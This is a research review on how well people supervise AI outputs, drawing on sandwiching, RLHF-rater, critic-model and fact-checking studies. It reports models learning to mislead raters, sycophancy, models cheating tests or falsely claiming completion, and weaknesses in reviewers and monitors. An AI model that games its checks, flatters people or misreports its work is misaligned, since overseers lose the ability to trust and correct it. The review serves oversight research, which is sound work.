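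Recchia and colleagues read all 72 of the successful conversations. In 20 of them, the model had first given the wrong answer but then supported the right one during the conversation. Another 12 succeeded for reasons unrelated to good questioning. For example, some participants seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, and some learned nothing useful but still picked the right option. In the remaining 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Questioning the model therefore worked as intended in about a fifth of the cases where it was needed.

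Half the participants had also read an argument from the model for each option before they began. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the model's direct answer was wrong, those who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate (p < .001). Si and colleagues had found the same benefit in their fact-checking study, but there accuracy fell when the model was right. It did not fall in this study, although the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

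### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

In the first experiment, people could check the model's answers only by asking the model. In the second, Recchia and colleagues let 106 freelancers in Britain search the web. Each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. They estimated how likely each option was to be right, read GPT-4's answer, and revised their estimate. Then they researched the question for about 20 minutes without AI and revised their estimate again. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

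Half the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it (p = .19). The final estimates of people with the list, measured in log odds, favoured the right answer by about 0.3 standard deviations less, which was not significant either. The suggestions may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert to useful information.

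More worryingly, after searching the web, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, including the wrong ones. They showed some discernment, since the odds they gave to GPT-4's answer grew by about twice as large a factor between their first and last estimates when it was right as when it was wrong. But they still moved towards the wrong answers, even in a later group of 39 people who earned an extra $15 for nearly every question they got right.

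Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain several true statements, and a reviewer who looks those up will keep finding support for it. Confirmation bias therefore needs a different remedy from automation bias. A reviewer who skips the check needs more time or a stronger incentive to do it, but one who checks in a biased way could use extra time to collect more support for the wrong answer.

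The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. GPT-4 may have made mistakes on questions where the available information is misleading or hard to interpret, so an unbiased reader of the same websites might have made them too. In a better test, people would research the same questions with and without seeing GPT-4's answers, and researchers would compare their accuracy in each condition on the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

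Ten other people did the task without any AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Scores in the main experiment varied much less, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points among people who had no list, compared with 12 among the ten. Anyone who accepted every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%, so we would expect people who mostly deferred to cluster tightly around 74%, as these did. GPT-4's answers may have helped the weakest participants and held back the strongest, but ten people are too few to settle this, and the researchers did not assign them at random.

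### Deference as the baseline

The easiest way to supervise a model is to accept every answer, so any protocol that takes people's time should be compared with that. Most debate experiments had instead compared debate with consultancy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which a protocol had helped human judges do better than they did with a modern model that argued for the answer it preferred.

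It is not enough either for people to score higher on average than they would by always accepting the model's answers. Participants in the 2022 experiment did so, perhaps mostly by supplying knowledge that the model lacked. Researchers also need to report accuracy separately for questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong. In the first 2025 experiment, two-sided arguments helped people catch the model's errors, but this was hard to see from the overall scores of 69% and 73%.

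HCI researchers had for years separated cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, as Bansal and colleagues did in their study of explanations. Bowman and colleagues noted that study's finding that people do worse when they see an AI's answer before attempting the problem, and remarked that their own participants seemed to have noticed the same thing. But they did not separate right answers from wrong ones in their main results, which give only overall accuracy and confidence.

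Recchia and colleagues did draw on earlier reviews of automation bias and on the meta-analysis of people working with AI. They showed people arguments for both options because psychologists had found in 1984 that considering the opposite view reduces bias. Their own contribution was to point out that pooled knowledge can look like successful supervision.

Recchia and colleagues also describe a problem that could affect any protocol. A judge in a debate is supposed to start without knowing which side the model favours, but an employee testing whether a powerful model is trustworthy will usually know, or guess, what the model would say about itself. They suggest that this expectation could bias the employee before the debate begins. Nobody in their experiments judged a model's trustworthiness, so this remains a prediction.

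### Do the results hold for newer models?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old. Newer models can help people better, but they probably produce fewer of the contradictions that the most successful questioners relied on. Participants in the first experiment also had only four questions each, so they had little chance to learn when to doubt the model.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested 650 people and two models on questions from MMLU, the source of the exam questions in the 2022 experiment. On mathematics, people who used GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone, partly because they often gave the model a less complete version of the question than a benchmark does. People who used Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model, did no worse than it did alone, because they could spot some of its more frequent mistakes. Across all subjects, GPT-4o scored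 an average of 25 percentage points higher than Llama when the models worked alone, but only five to nine points higher when people used them.

*Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that look up documents before they answer. People working with a model beat the model alone, and they added more to two small models than to a large one. Both results fit the prediction that a person's knowledge adds less as the model improves.

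*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who used language models with the models alone. On LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, the novices averaged 42% and the models 61%. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which were written to be extremely difficult, the novices averaged 28% and the best model 21%. On two other tests, novices with AI outscored human experts. Sandwiching assumes that experts can do better than the non-experts and the model, so on such tests researchers would need another source of reliable answers.

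Professionals can have this problem too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors who assess skin conditions each answered 16 questions with a model's help. Nobody had told them that some of its answers and citations were wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they should not have.

In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) ran a sandwiching test with more recent models, but had the model question the user instead of the reverse. A non-expert wants a website, and the model has to write a detailed specification for it. The model breaks the project into small parts and, for each part, asks the user to choose between a few options or rank them. Users can also reply that they don't know or don't care. The score is the share of the user's requirements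 that the finished specification meets.

| Requirements met | No questions | Free conversation | Structured choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline result is a 54% improvement for Gemini with structured choices compared with free conversation. But free conversation did worse than no questions at all for two of the three models. Compared with no questions, structured choices improved the score by 39% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and 4% for Claude.

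In the main tests, Zhou and colleagues used a second AI to play the non-expert and a third to grade the results, so they measured how well the method works with a simulated user who answers questions patiently. Their score measures whether a model has understood what someone wants, but not whether that person would notice if the model then built something else.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol of this kind in production.

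## Raters misled by models trained to win their approval

The model in the sandwiching experiments stayed the same no matter how often people accepted wrong answers. RLHF uses raters' choices to train the model, so a weakness in their judgement can systematically affect its answers.

### How training moves the errors

RLHF makes answers with high reward-model scores more common, but most versions also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. If r is an answer's score and β is the weight of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of the model giving answer A rather than answer B by

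e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose raters prefer a confident mistake to a hesitant truth 60% of the time. The reward model would then score the confident mistake only 0.4 points higher. But if β is 0.1, fully optimized training would multiply the odds of the confident mistake by about 57. Real training falls short of full optimization, but a slight preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in the model.

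Training also changes which errors remain. Suppose that out of 100 answers from a model, 60 are right, 20 have obvious errors and 20 have subtle ones. Raters approve 90% of the right answers, 10% of those with obvious errors and 80% of those with subtle errors. Training then makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how often raters approve it.

| | Before training | After training |
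|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60% | 75% |
| Obvious errors | 20% | 3% |
| Subtle errors | 20% | 22% |
| Share of wrong answers that raters approve | 45% | 72% |
| Approved wrong answers, as a share of all answers | 18% | 18% |

The model has improved and the raters are as careful as before, but just as many wrong answers get past them. The raters' experience is also misleading. They used to catch 22 errors in every 100 answers and now catch seven, so the model may seem to them about three times as reliable, even though its true error rate has only fallen from 40% to 25%.

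In the classic automation studies, the machine's faults did not depend on the operator's weaknesses. Skitka chose the 12 events on which the cockpit aid would fail, and they were the same for every participant. A radiologist and an AI may both miss a tumour because it is faint, but the AI doesn't start missing more of the tumours that this radiologist tends to overlook.

Alignment researchers described the risk before testing it on people. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) warned that if an evaluator doesn't check carefully, a model might learn to give answers that look good but are flawed in ways that exploit human biases.

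### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two tasks that had known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes with the text to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

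The raters saw answers from each model before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. The reward did not come from their judgements. For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one model on earlier human judgements of similar arguments, and another on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because people in a pilot study usually wrote two or three simple tests.

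| | Questions, judgements of arguments | Questions, general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval of all answers | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Raters' error rate, before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Raters' error rate, after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

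The models' true accuracy barely changed. In the first column, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

Complacency does not explain why the students' checks stopped working. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model, compared with 540 on each from the untrained one, and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained model misled raters because its wrong programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, while the untrained model's programs often failed the first. In one case, a rater approved a program from the trained model that passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the rater's first test. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so raters had to depend more on their own tests.

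When answering the questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. In the fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, self-contradiction was the most common reason people gave for catching a wrong explanation, so training for approval can remove a clue that people use to spot errors.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy rose, and raters' approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards.

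### How ordinary was the training?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs in the training code may explain much of that paper's result. The code cut the texts so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer in about 88% of cases. The reward model did not see the text at all, so training could only teach the model to sound right.

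Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using full texts, a newer model and different prompts. Accuracy rose to about 70%, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. They still saw none when they shortened the texts again, so the newer model or the prompts may have mattered as much as the missing text. They did not repeat the human judging or rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

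Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information because real raters don't have time to check long texts. They also said cutting texts short is common in practice.

Even if this criticism is correct, people did approve more of the trained models' wrong answers. But the criticism casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would produce such models. The experiment is best read as showing what happens when a reward cannot track the truth. Alignment researchers expect to face that situation with models that know more than their raters, but it was less typical of RLHF in 2024, when raters could still judge many of the answers they saw.

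### Confidence, length and fluency

A year earlier, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had examined what raters respond to. The researchers gave models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the answers, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. For comparison, the researchers carefully marked errors in 300 examples themselves.

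Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when an answer was assertive. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68. The correlation may partly reflect that better answers deserve to sound confident, but that can't explain the missed errors.

A bad impression on one point also affected how raters judged other points. When Hosking and colleagues paired a question with an answer to a different question, crowdworkers marked the answer down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, although its facts had not changed.

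Psychologists had found similar habits decades earlier. In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo showed that when an issue mattered little to people, nine arguments persuaded them more than three, even if the arguments were weak. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz reported in 1999 that people were more likely to believe a statement printed in a colour that was easy to read. In 2004, Paul Price and Eric Stone found that people preferred an overconfident financial adviser to a better calibrated one.

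Hosking and colleagues drew on sociolinguistics, a neighbouring literature, for research on how a speaker's style affects whether listeners find them intelligent and trustworthy. They used it to frame their hypotheses about assertive and complex writing, so they took it up by the definitions used here. They also cited an experiment in which people trusted a robot in an emergency evacuation despite evidence that they shouldn't. Wen and colleagues cited Hosking and other machine-learning studies of raters' shortcuts, but nothing on automation bias. Alignment researchers therefore mostly rediscovered that people mistake polished writing for accurate writing.

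### Telling raters what they want to hear

A sycophantic model agrees with people or flatters them at the expense of the truth. The best-known early study is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. Hosking and colleagues summarise it as finding that optimising for people's preferences can make models more sycophantic and less truthful. Wen and colleagues note that its experiments on misleading people used a prompt that told the model to deceive. Those experiments therefore don't show that a model would mislead people without such a prompt.

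The usual measures of reliance can overlook sycophancy. RAIR and RSR exclude cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start. If an AI learns a person's view and repeats it, their shared mistakes are excluded, so the AI could do harm by confirming errors while both measures stayed high.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal keeping sycophancy in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the update had done well in trials with users. The approval came from ordinary users rather than paid raters, who are instructed to look for errors.

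Newer models still produce work that looks finished when it isn't. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, collect figures that developers published in spring 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. As with the shortened texts, no honest attempt could succeed. The figures count attempts, so they don't show how many people the models fooled. Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

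### Giving the rater a critic

Alignment researchers have mainly responded by training a second AI that points out flaws to the rater. If this critic points out errors that raters overlook, those errors stop earning approval. In the earlier example, if a critic cut approval of subtle errors from 80% to 40%, 84% of the model's answers would be right after training, compared with 75% without the critic. Even if false criticisms made raters reject twice as many right answers, the figure would still be 83%. Training can therefore tolerate many false criticisms, at least as long as the critic finds errors that raters would miss.

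Saunders and colleagues tested whether criticisms written by a model help people find flaws in summaries of short texts. People who had this help found about 50% more flaws. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that someone had written to be misleading. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, although their own summaries were harder to criticise. But the researchers found no clear sign that models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them, so a model might still detect a bad answer without telling the rater why it was bad.

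Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the rankings became the reward for training CriticGPT. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had caught it, which partly guards against training a critic that only sounds perceptive.

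To test the critic, McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to compare critiques of code in which someone had already found a real ChatGPT error. The contractors knew what the error was but not who had written each critique. The human reviewers came from the group that trained ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

| Comparison | How often contractors preferred the first |
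|---|---|
| CriticGPT against an unaided person | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT against an unaided person | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT as a critic | 62.7% |

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT outperform those without it 60% of the time. That figure measures how often another contractor preferred their critiques, not how many bugs they caught. Raters' preferences are an awkward way to evaluate help for raters, because the original problem is that raters prefer what sounds right. Better evidence comes from bugs that contractors had inserted, because the contractors could check each critique against a known bug. CriticGPT and ChatGPT both caught many more of these bugs than the human reviewers did.

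### Bugs found and bugs invented

Critics also report bugs that don't exist. The more problems a critique lists, the more likely it is to include the real one, and the more likely it is to include a false one too. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 critiques of each answer and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

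A larger bonus favours longer lists of criticisms. CriticGPT reported nonexistent and trivial problems much more often than people did. People working with CriticGPT reported them at a rate in between, and their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, so their main contribution was to remove bad criticisms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between comprehensiveness and bad criticisms would produce the best training data, and OpenAI acknowledges that invented bugs sometimes lead trainers to label answers wrongly.

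The contractors received the critic's comments already entered in their review form. They often kept or deleted comments but added their own less often. This was predictable from research on automation, since Skitka's participants had also tended to miss what their automated aid did not flag. It would have been more cautious to have contractors search the code before seeing the critic's comments. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* doesn't test this order and cites no research on trust in automation. Seeing the comments first may have led contractors to miss some bugs that the critic had also missed, although they still wrote more comprehensive critiques with the critic than without it.

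In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person read the critique and agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers this much only 6% of the time. CriticGPT probably found real errors, but the comparison overstates how much it helped, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and some people may have agreed with criticisms that were wrong.

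In one kind of experiment, McAleese and colleagues directly measured whether critics improve judgement. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem and had 20 minutes to choose the one that worked, without running either. An early critic made no significant difference. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve such hard problems, and a single critique could not spot the bugs in its wrong solutions. The researchers had not tried giving the critic more computing power, so a stronger one might have done better.

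They also did not compare a model trained on critic-assisted ratings to one trained on unaided ratings, because this would have cost too much. Such an experiment would show whether training on assisted ratings just shifts the model's errors to ones that both the person and the critic miss. CriticGPT could cause the same problem, since it was trained on contractors' ratings and might learn to please them.

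### Code review at OpenAI

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was not suitable for practical use. Their reviewer at OpenAI can search a whole code repository and run programs, whereas most earlier systems saw only the proposed change and perhaps a few surrounding lines. In October 2025, it reviewed more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company.

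They chose to have the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Let p be the chance that a comment is correct, S the cost that a correct comment saves, V the cost of checking it and F the extra cost of a false alarm. The comment is worth making if

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0

which means that p must exceed (V + F) / (S + F). Suppose a real bug would cost an hour and checking a comment takes five minutes. If a false alarm costs a further ten minutes, the reviewer should comment when it is at least 21% sure. If each false alarm also damages trust so much that it costs an hour, the threshold rises to 54%.

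Trębacz and colleagues want the opposite balance for the automatic checks used in training, which should catch as many errors as possible even if they raise more false alarms. They therefore advise against using one system for both purposes. Their advice agrees with decades of research on how operators respond to false alarms, though they do not refer to it.

They recognise that when a reviewer comments less often, teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety. They call this over-reliance "a serious risk" and say that human-factors research on how reviewers and developers should interact is a promising next step.

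Most of Trębacz and colleagues' evidence that the reviewer works concerns how often programmers act on its comments. Programmers changed their code after 53% of comments on human-written changes and 46% of comments on changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Neither figure measures how many comments were right or how many bugs the reviewer missed. The same underlying model writes and reviews the Codex changes, so it may overlook its own mistakes. The researchers compare the two rates to watch for this, and conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code. The lower rate for Codex could mean that the reviewer is worse at judging its own model's code, but it could also have other causes, such as differences in the kinds of changes people give to Codex.

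### When AI does the alignment research

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, apply the argument to several researchers' proposal to use AI agents for alignment research. The agents would run experiments and gather evidence about whether the next generation of AI is safe, and people would review the results. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents have no hidden aims, this evidence could convince people that a dangerous system is safe.

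Much of this research consists of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how well an honesty test in an artificial setting predicts a model's behaviour elsewhere. Agents trained on human feedback for such tasks will tend to make the mistakes that people fail to notice. People who then review the agents' work have to look for the kinds of errors that earlier reviewers missed.

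In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, the first sign of the error may be harm from a system that developers have already released.

Mistakes can also survive when researchers combine results. If ten studies each had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be 10% or more. Agents with the same training are likely to make similar assumptions, so their studies may be less independent than they appear.

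Bowkis and colleagues offer no experiment to support this argument, and two parts of it are in tension. They expect agents to make errors that people tend to miss, but also errors unlike any a person would make. Their example of the second kind is an agent that names a test for deceptive behaviour "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer who had never seen such a mistake might overlook it, but once they had noticed it, they could easily find it again, and training on their feedback would then make it rarer.

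Human researchers also write for the approval of reviewers and funders. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and claim only that the pressure on AI research is stronger. They cite a 2012 review of automation bias by Kate Goddard and colleagues to support the point that people who must review a lot of work quickly catch fewer errors. The earlier research supports this point, but their central claim about optimisation goes beyond it.

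To test the claim, they suggest having one group prompt an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another group, with AI assistance, tries to find the errors. This would show which errors escape review, but not whether ordinary training produces them.

### Has HCI studied an adviser that learns to persuade?

The HCI experiments on explanations used advice that was not adjusted based on readers' responses. They show that wrong but convincing advice does harm, but they don't show how the advice would change if it were optimized to convince people.

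Other HCI researchers have come closer by studying "dark patterns", which are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, and recommendation systems that learn from users' clicks. Companies refine both by keeping what works on people. But this research mainly concerns what people buy, watch or agree to, and seldom whether they can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Airport screening also involves opponents who adapt, because smugglers can learn where screeners fail to look, but the X-ray machine that screeners depend on does not adapt along with the smugglers.

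Optimisation against the reviewer's judgement of accuracy therefore appears to be new. It also casts doubt on remedies HCI researchers have tested with advisers that don't learn. A model trained for approval may stop contradicting itself, and simple checks can fail, as the students' tests did. Planted errors are useful only while they resemble the model's real errors, and training could make those less like anything the designer thought to plant.

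Asking raters to record their own answers before they see the model's may be more reliable, because the model's wording cannot influence answers they have already given. This would still fail if the model learned to make the same mistakes that raters make on their own.

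## Google DeepMind's fact-checking raters

A Google DeepMind project treated help for raters as an HCI problem from the start, unlike OpenAI's work on critics. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on the work in progress, Bridgers (2024) warned that an AI assistant can raise raters' average accuracy while making them worse on the items the assistant gets wrong.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence might be "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", from an answer about why some lakes are green. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as the right answer.

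The team then trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check such sentences. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations as evidence, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the majority verdict of the rest, about 33 on average. They used the share of those runs that agreed with the majority as the AI's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs call a sentence accurate, the confidence is 0.61.

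The human raters were 475 online workers, who could research each sentence on the web. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of the five or so people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI.

### Dividing the work by confidence

People were worse than the AI overall, but their accuracy fell less on the sentences that the AI was unsure about. Jain and colleagues therefore let the AI decide every sentence on which its confidence was above 0.62, and let a majority vote of people decide the other 280. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. The gain for the whole set is

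(71.3 − 60.5) × 280 / 1,918 = 10.8 × 0.146 = 1.6 points

which lifts the total from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct sentences. The difference was statistically significant (p = .012), and the result is complementary performance.

The same figures show that this method can't catch the AI's confident mistakes. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and about 111 of those were among the 280 that people saw. The AI made the other 125 or so errors confidently, and no person checked them, so even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. The raters did have one advantage over airport screeners. Errors were not rare for them, because the AI was wrong on about 40% of the sentences they saw.

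The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold because it gave close to the best result on these same sentences, and they acknowledge that they should have chosen it on separate data. The gain does not depend on that exact number, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. Later groups of raters also outperformed the AI on the same 280 sentences, but only a test on new sentences could rule out that the AI happened to do unusually badly on these.

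Machine-learning researchers call this arrangement selective prediction, or learning to defer. Earlier experiments had found that handing a case over can change how people judge it. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), which used data from nature conservation, people became more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred to them but were not shown its prediction. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding doubtful predictions from clinicians undid part of the harm from an inaccurate AI, but clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained made more false negatives. Jain and colleagues studied a different design choice, the help that people get with the cases the AI hands over.

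### What to show the rater

The assistant was right 60.5% of the time, less often than people working without it, but the quotations it found on the web could still be useful even when its verdict was wrong. To test this, the researchers formed ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, eight saw different parts of the AI's fact-check, and one saw two fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts, as in a one-turn debate.

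These are the average scores of individual raters on the 280 sentences, where the paper gives them:

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
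| Two opposing fact-checks | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row. The 71.3% in the table only happens to equal the majority-vote score given earlier.)

Showing raters the full fact-check without a confidence score raised their accuracy most when the AI was right and lowered it most when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence to the full fact-check did not prevent that drop. When the AI was wrong, a verdict with only a confidence score also made raters significantly less accurate, and a verdict alone lowered their accuracy, though not quite significantly.

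Search results with quoted evidence were the only help that improved raters' accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. This finding agrees with Fok and Weld's argument that people benefit from something they can check. It also extends a result from Si and colleagues, whose fact-checkers did better with Wikipedia passages than with ChatGPT's explanations when ChatGPT was wrong.

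The advantage of evidence is less certain than the paper suggests. Its overall improvement had a p-value of .023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the unassisted group. A standard (Bonferroni) correction for nine tests would require a value below about .006. Evidence helped significantly more than either the debate or verdicts with confidence, but not significantly more than the other forms of help. The paper also reports two different scores for the unassisted group, 69.3% beside one chart and 67.3% elsewhere. The separate scores for right and wrong verdicts fit the lower figure.

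This experiment compares debate with an assistant that argues for its own best answer, a comparison that most debate experiments leave out. Raters who saw both sides were not harmed by wrong verdicts, but they also did not benefit from right ones. They may have ignored the debate, which was twice as long as any other form of help. Jain and colleagues point out that they had not trained the model to argue for both sides, so a model with that training might help raters more.

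Vasconcelos and colleagues had found that a 50-cent bonus reduced over-reliance in mazes. Jain and colleagues offered to double raters' hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Without an assistant, those offered the bonus did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% compared with 61.4%), but the full fact-check misled them as badly as before. Extra effort may achieve less here because checking a chain of reasoning about a factual claim is much harder than seeing a line cross a wall in a maze.

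The team clearly drew on HCI research. They scored right and wrong verdicts separately and, in line with the 106-experiment meta-analysis, tested people where people outperform the AI. They also removed the AI's conclusions from the assistance because of earlier results on over-reliance. They used less of the older research on cockpits. Every assisted rater saw warnings that the fact-check could be wrong, but the full version still misled them. Skitka's second experiment had already shown that reminders to verify do little, but the paper does not cite it, so this part of the result is a rediscovery.

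### How the study defines over-reliance

Jain and colleagues count raters as over-relying on the AI if they make more mistakes than unassisted raters do on the sentences the AI gets wrong. This is a sensible adjustment to the ordinary measure, the share of wrong advice that people accept, because unassisted raters were wrong on 38.5% of those sentences without seeing the AI's verdict. The ordinary measure would count those mistakes as over-reliance. Comparing separate groups also avoids the side effects of asking people for a first answer, as Schemmer and colleagues did, although it can't show who changed their mind.

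The definition of under-reliance has no such adjustment. Every mistake a rater makes on a sentence that the AI gets right counts as under-reliance, so even the group without AI assistance had a rate of 28.7%. A rater who ignores the AI would therefore show no over-reliance and a good deal of under-reliance.

Both measures depend on whether the AI's final verdict was right, but raters in the evidence group never saw a verdict. Jain and colleagues note that the quotations may have been accurate and useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. The evidence may therefore have done no harm partly because it was mostly sound. A stricter test would give raters quotations that are genuine but misleading.

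Such a test matters because an AI could learn to choose misleading quotations. The software prevented the AI from inventing quotations by checking that each one appeared in the search results, but the AI could still leave out a source that disagreed. The team used a reward model trained on people's preferences to pick each fact-check that raters saw, which put slight pressure on the AI to look convincing. Training an AI on raters' approval of its evidence would increase that pressure much more, but the team did not try this.

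Access to evidence may also not be enough for raters who see a conclusion first. The fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* (2026) placed evidence beside every explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that explanations caused no more over-reliance in that experiment than having no explanation, and that participants often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. In the DeepMind study, people who saw evidence together with reasoning and verdicts over-relied on the AI. The results may not conflict, because Jain and colleagues compared these people with others who had no AI. An AI's answer could mislead people to a similar extent with or without an explanation.

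### Testing the 91.3%

The team reached the paper's headline accuracy of 91.3% by letting people with search results and quoted evidence decide the 280 sentences. The figure comes from an extra round of ratings, because the ten-group experiment had produced too few ratings per sentence for a good majority vote. In this round, 264 people rated sentences with the AI's evidence. Their individual ratings of the 280 sentences were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 84.5% of them.

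The researchers compared this result with the 89.3% from the first round, when raters had no help. However, they had opened the extra round to anyone who had taken part before, and they did not run an unassisted group alongside it. The two-point gain could therefore come from the evidence or from practice. Some raters may also have seen sentences they had already judged, since every round drew on the same 1,918.

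A last round makes it possible to separate these explanations. Around 471 people took part in each of four experiments, one of them without assistance, and many had done the task before. Using majority votes and the same threshold of 0.62, the totals for all 1,918 sentences were:

| Round | Help for raters | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 89.3% |
| Extra | Evidence | 91.3% |
| Last | None | 90.3% |
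| Last | Evidence | 90.5% |
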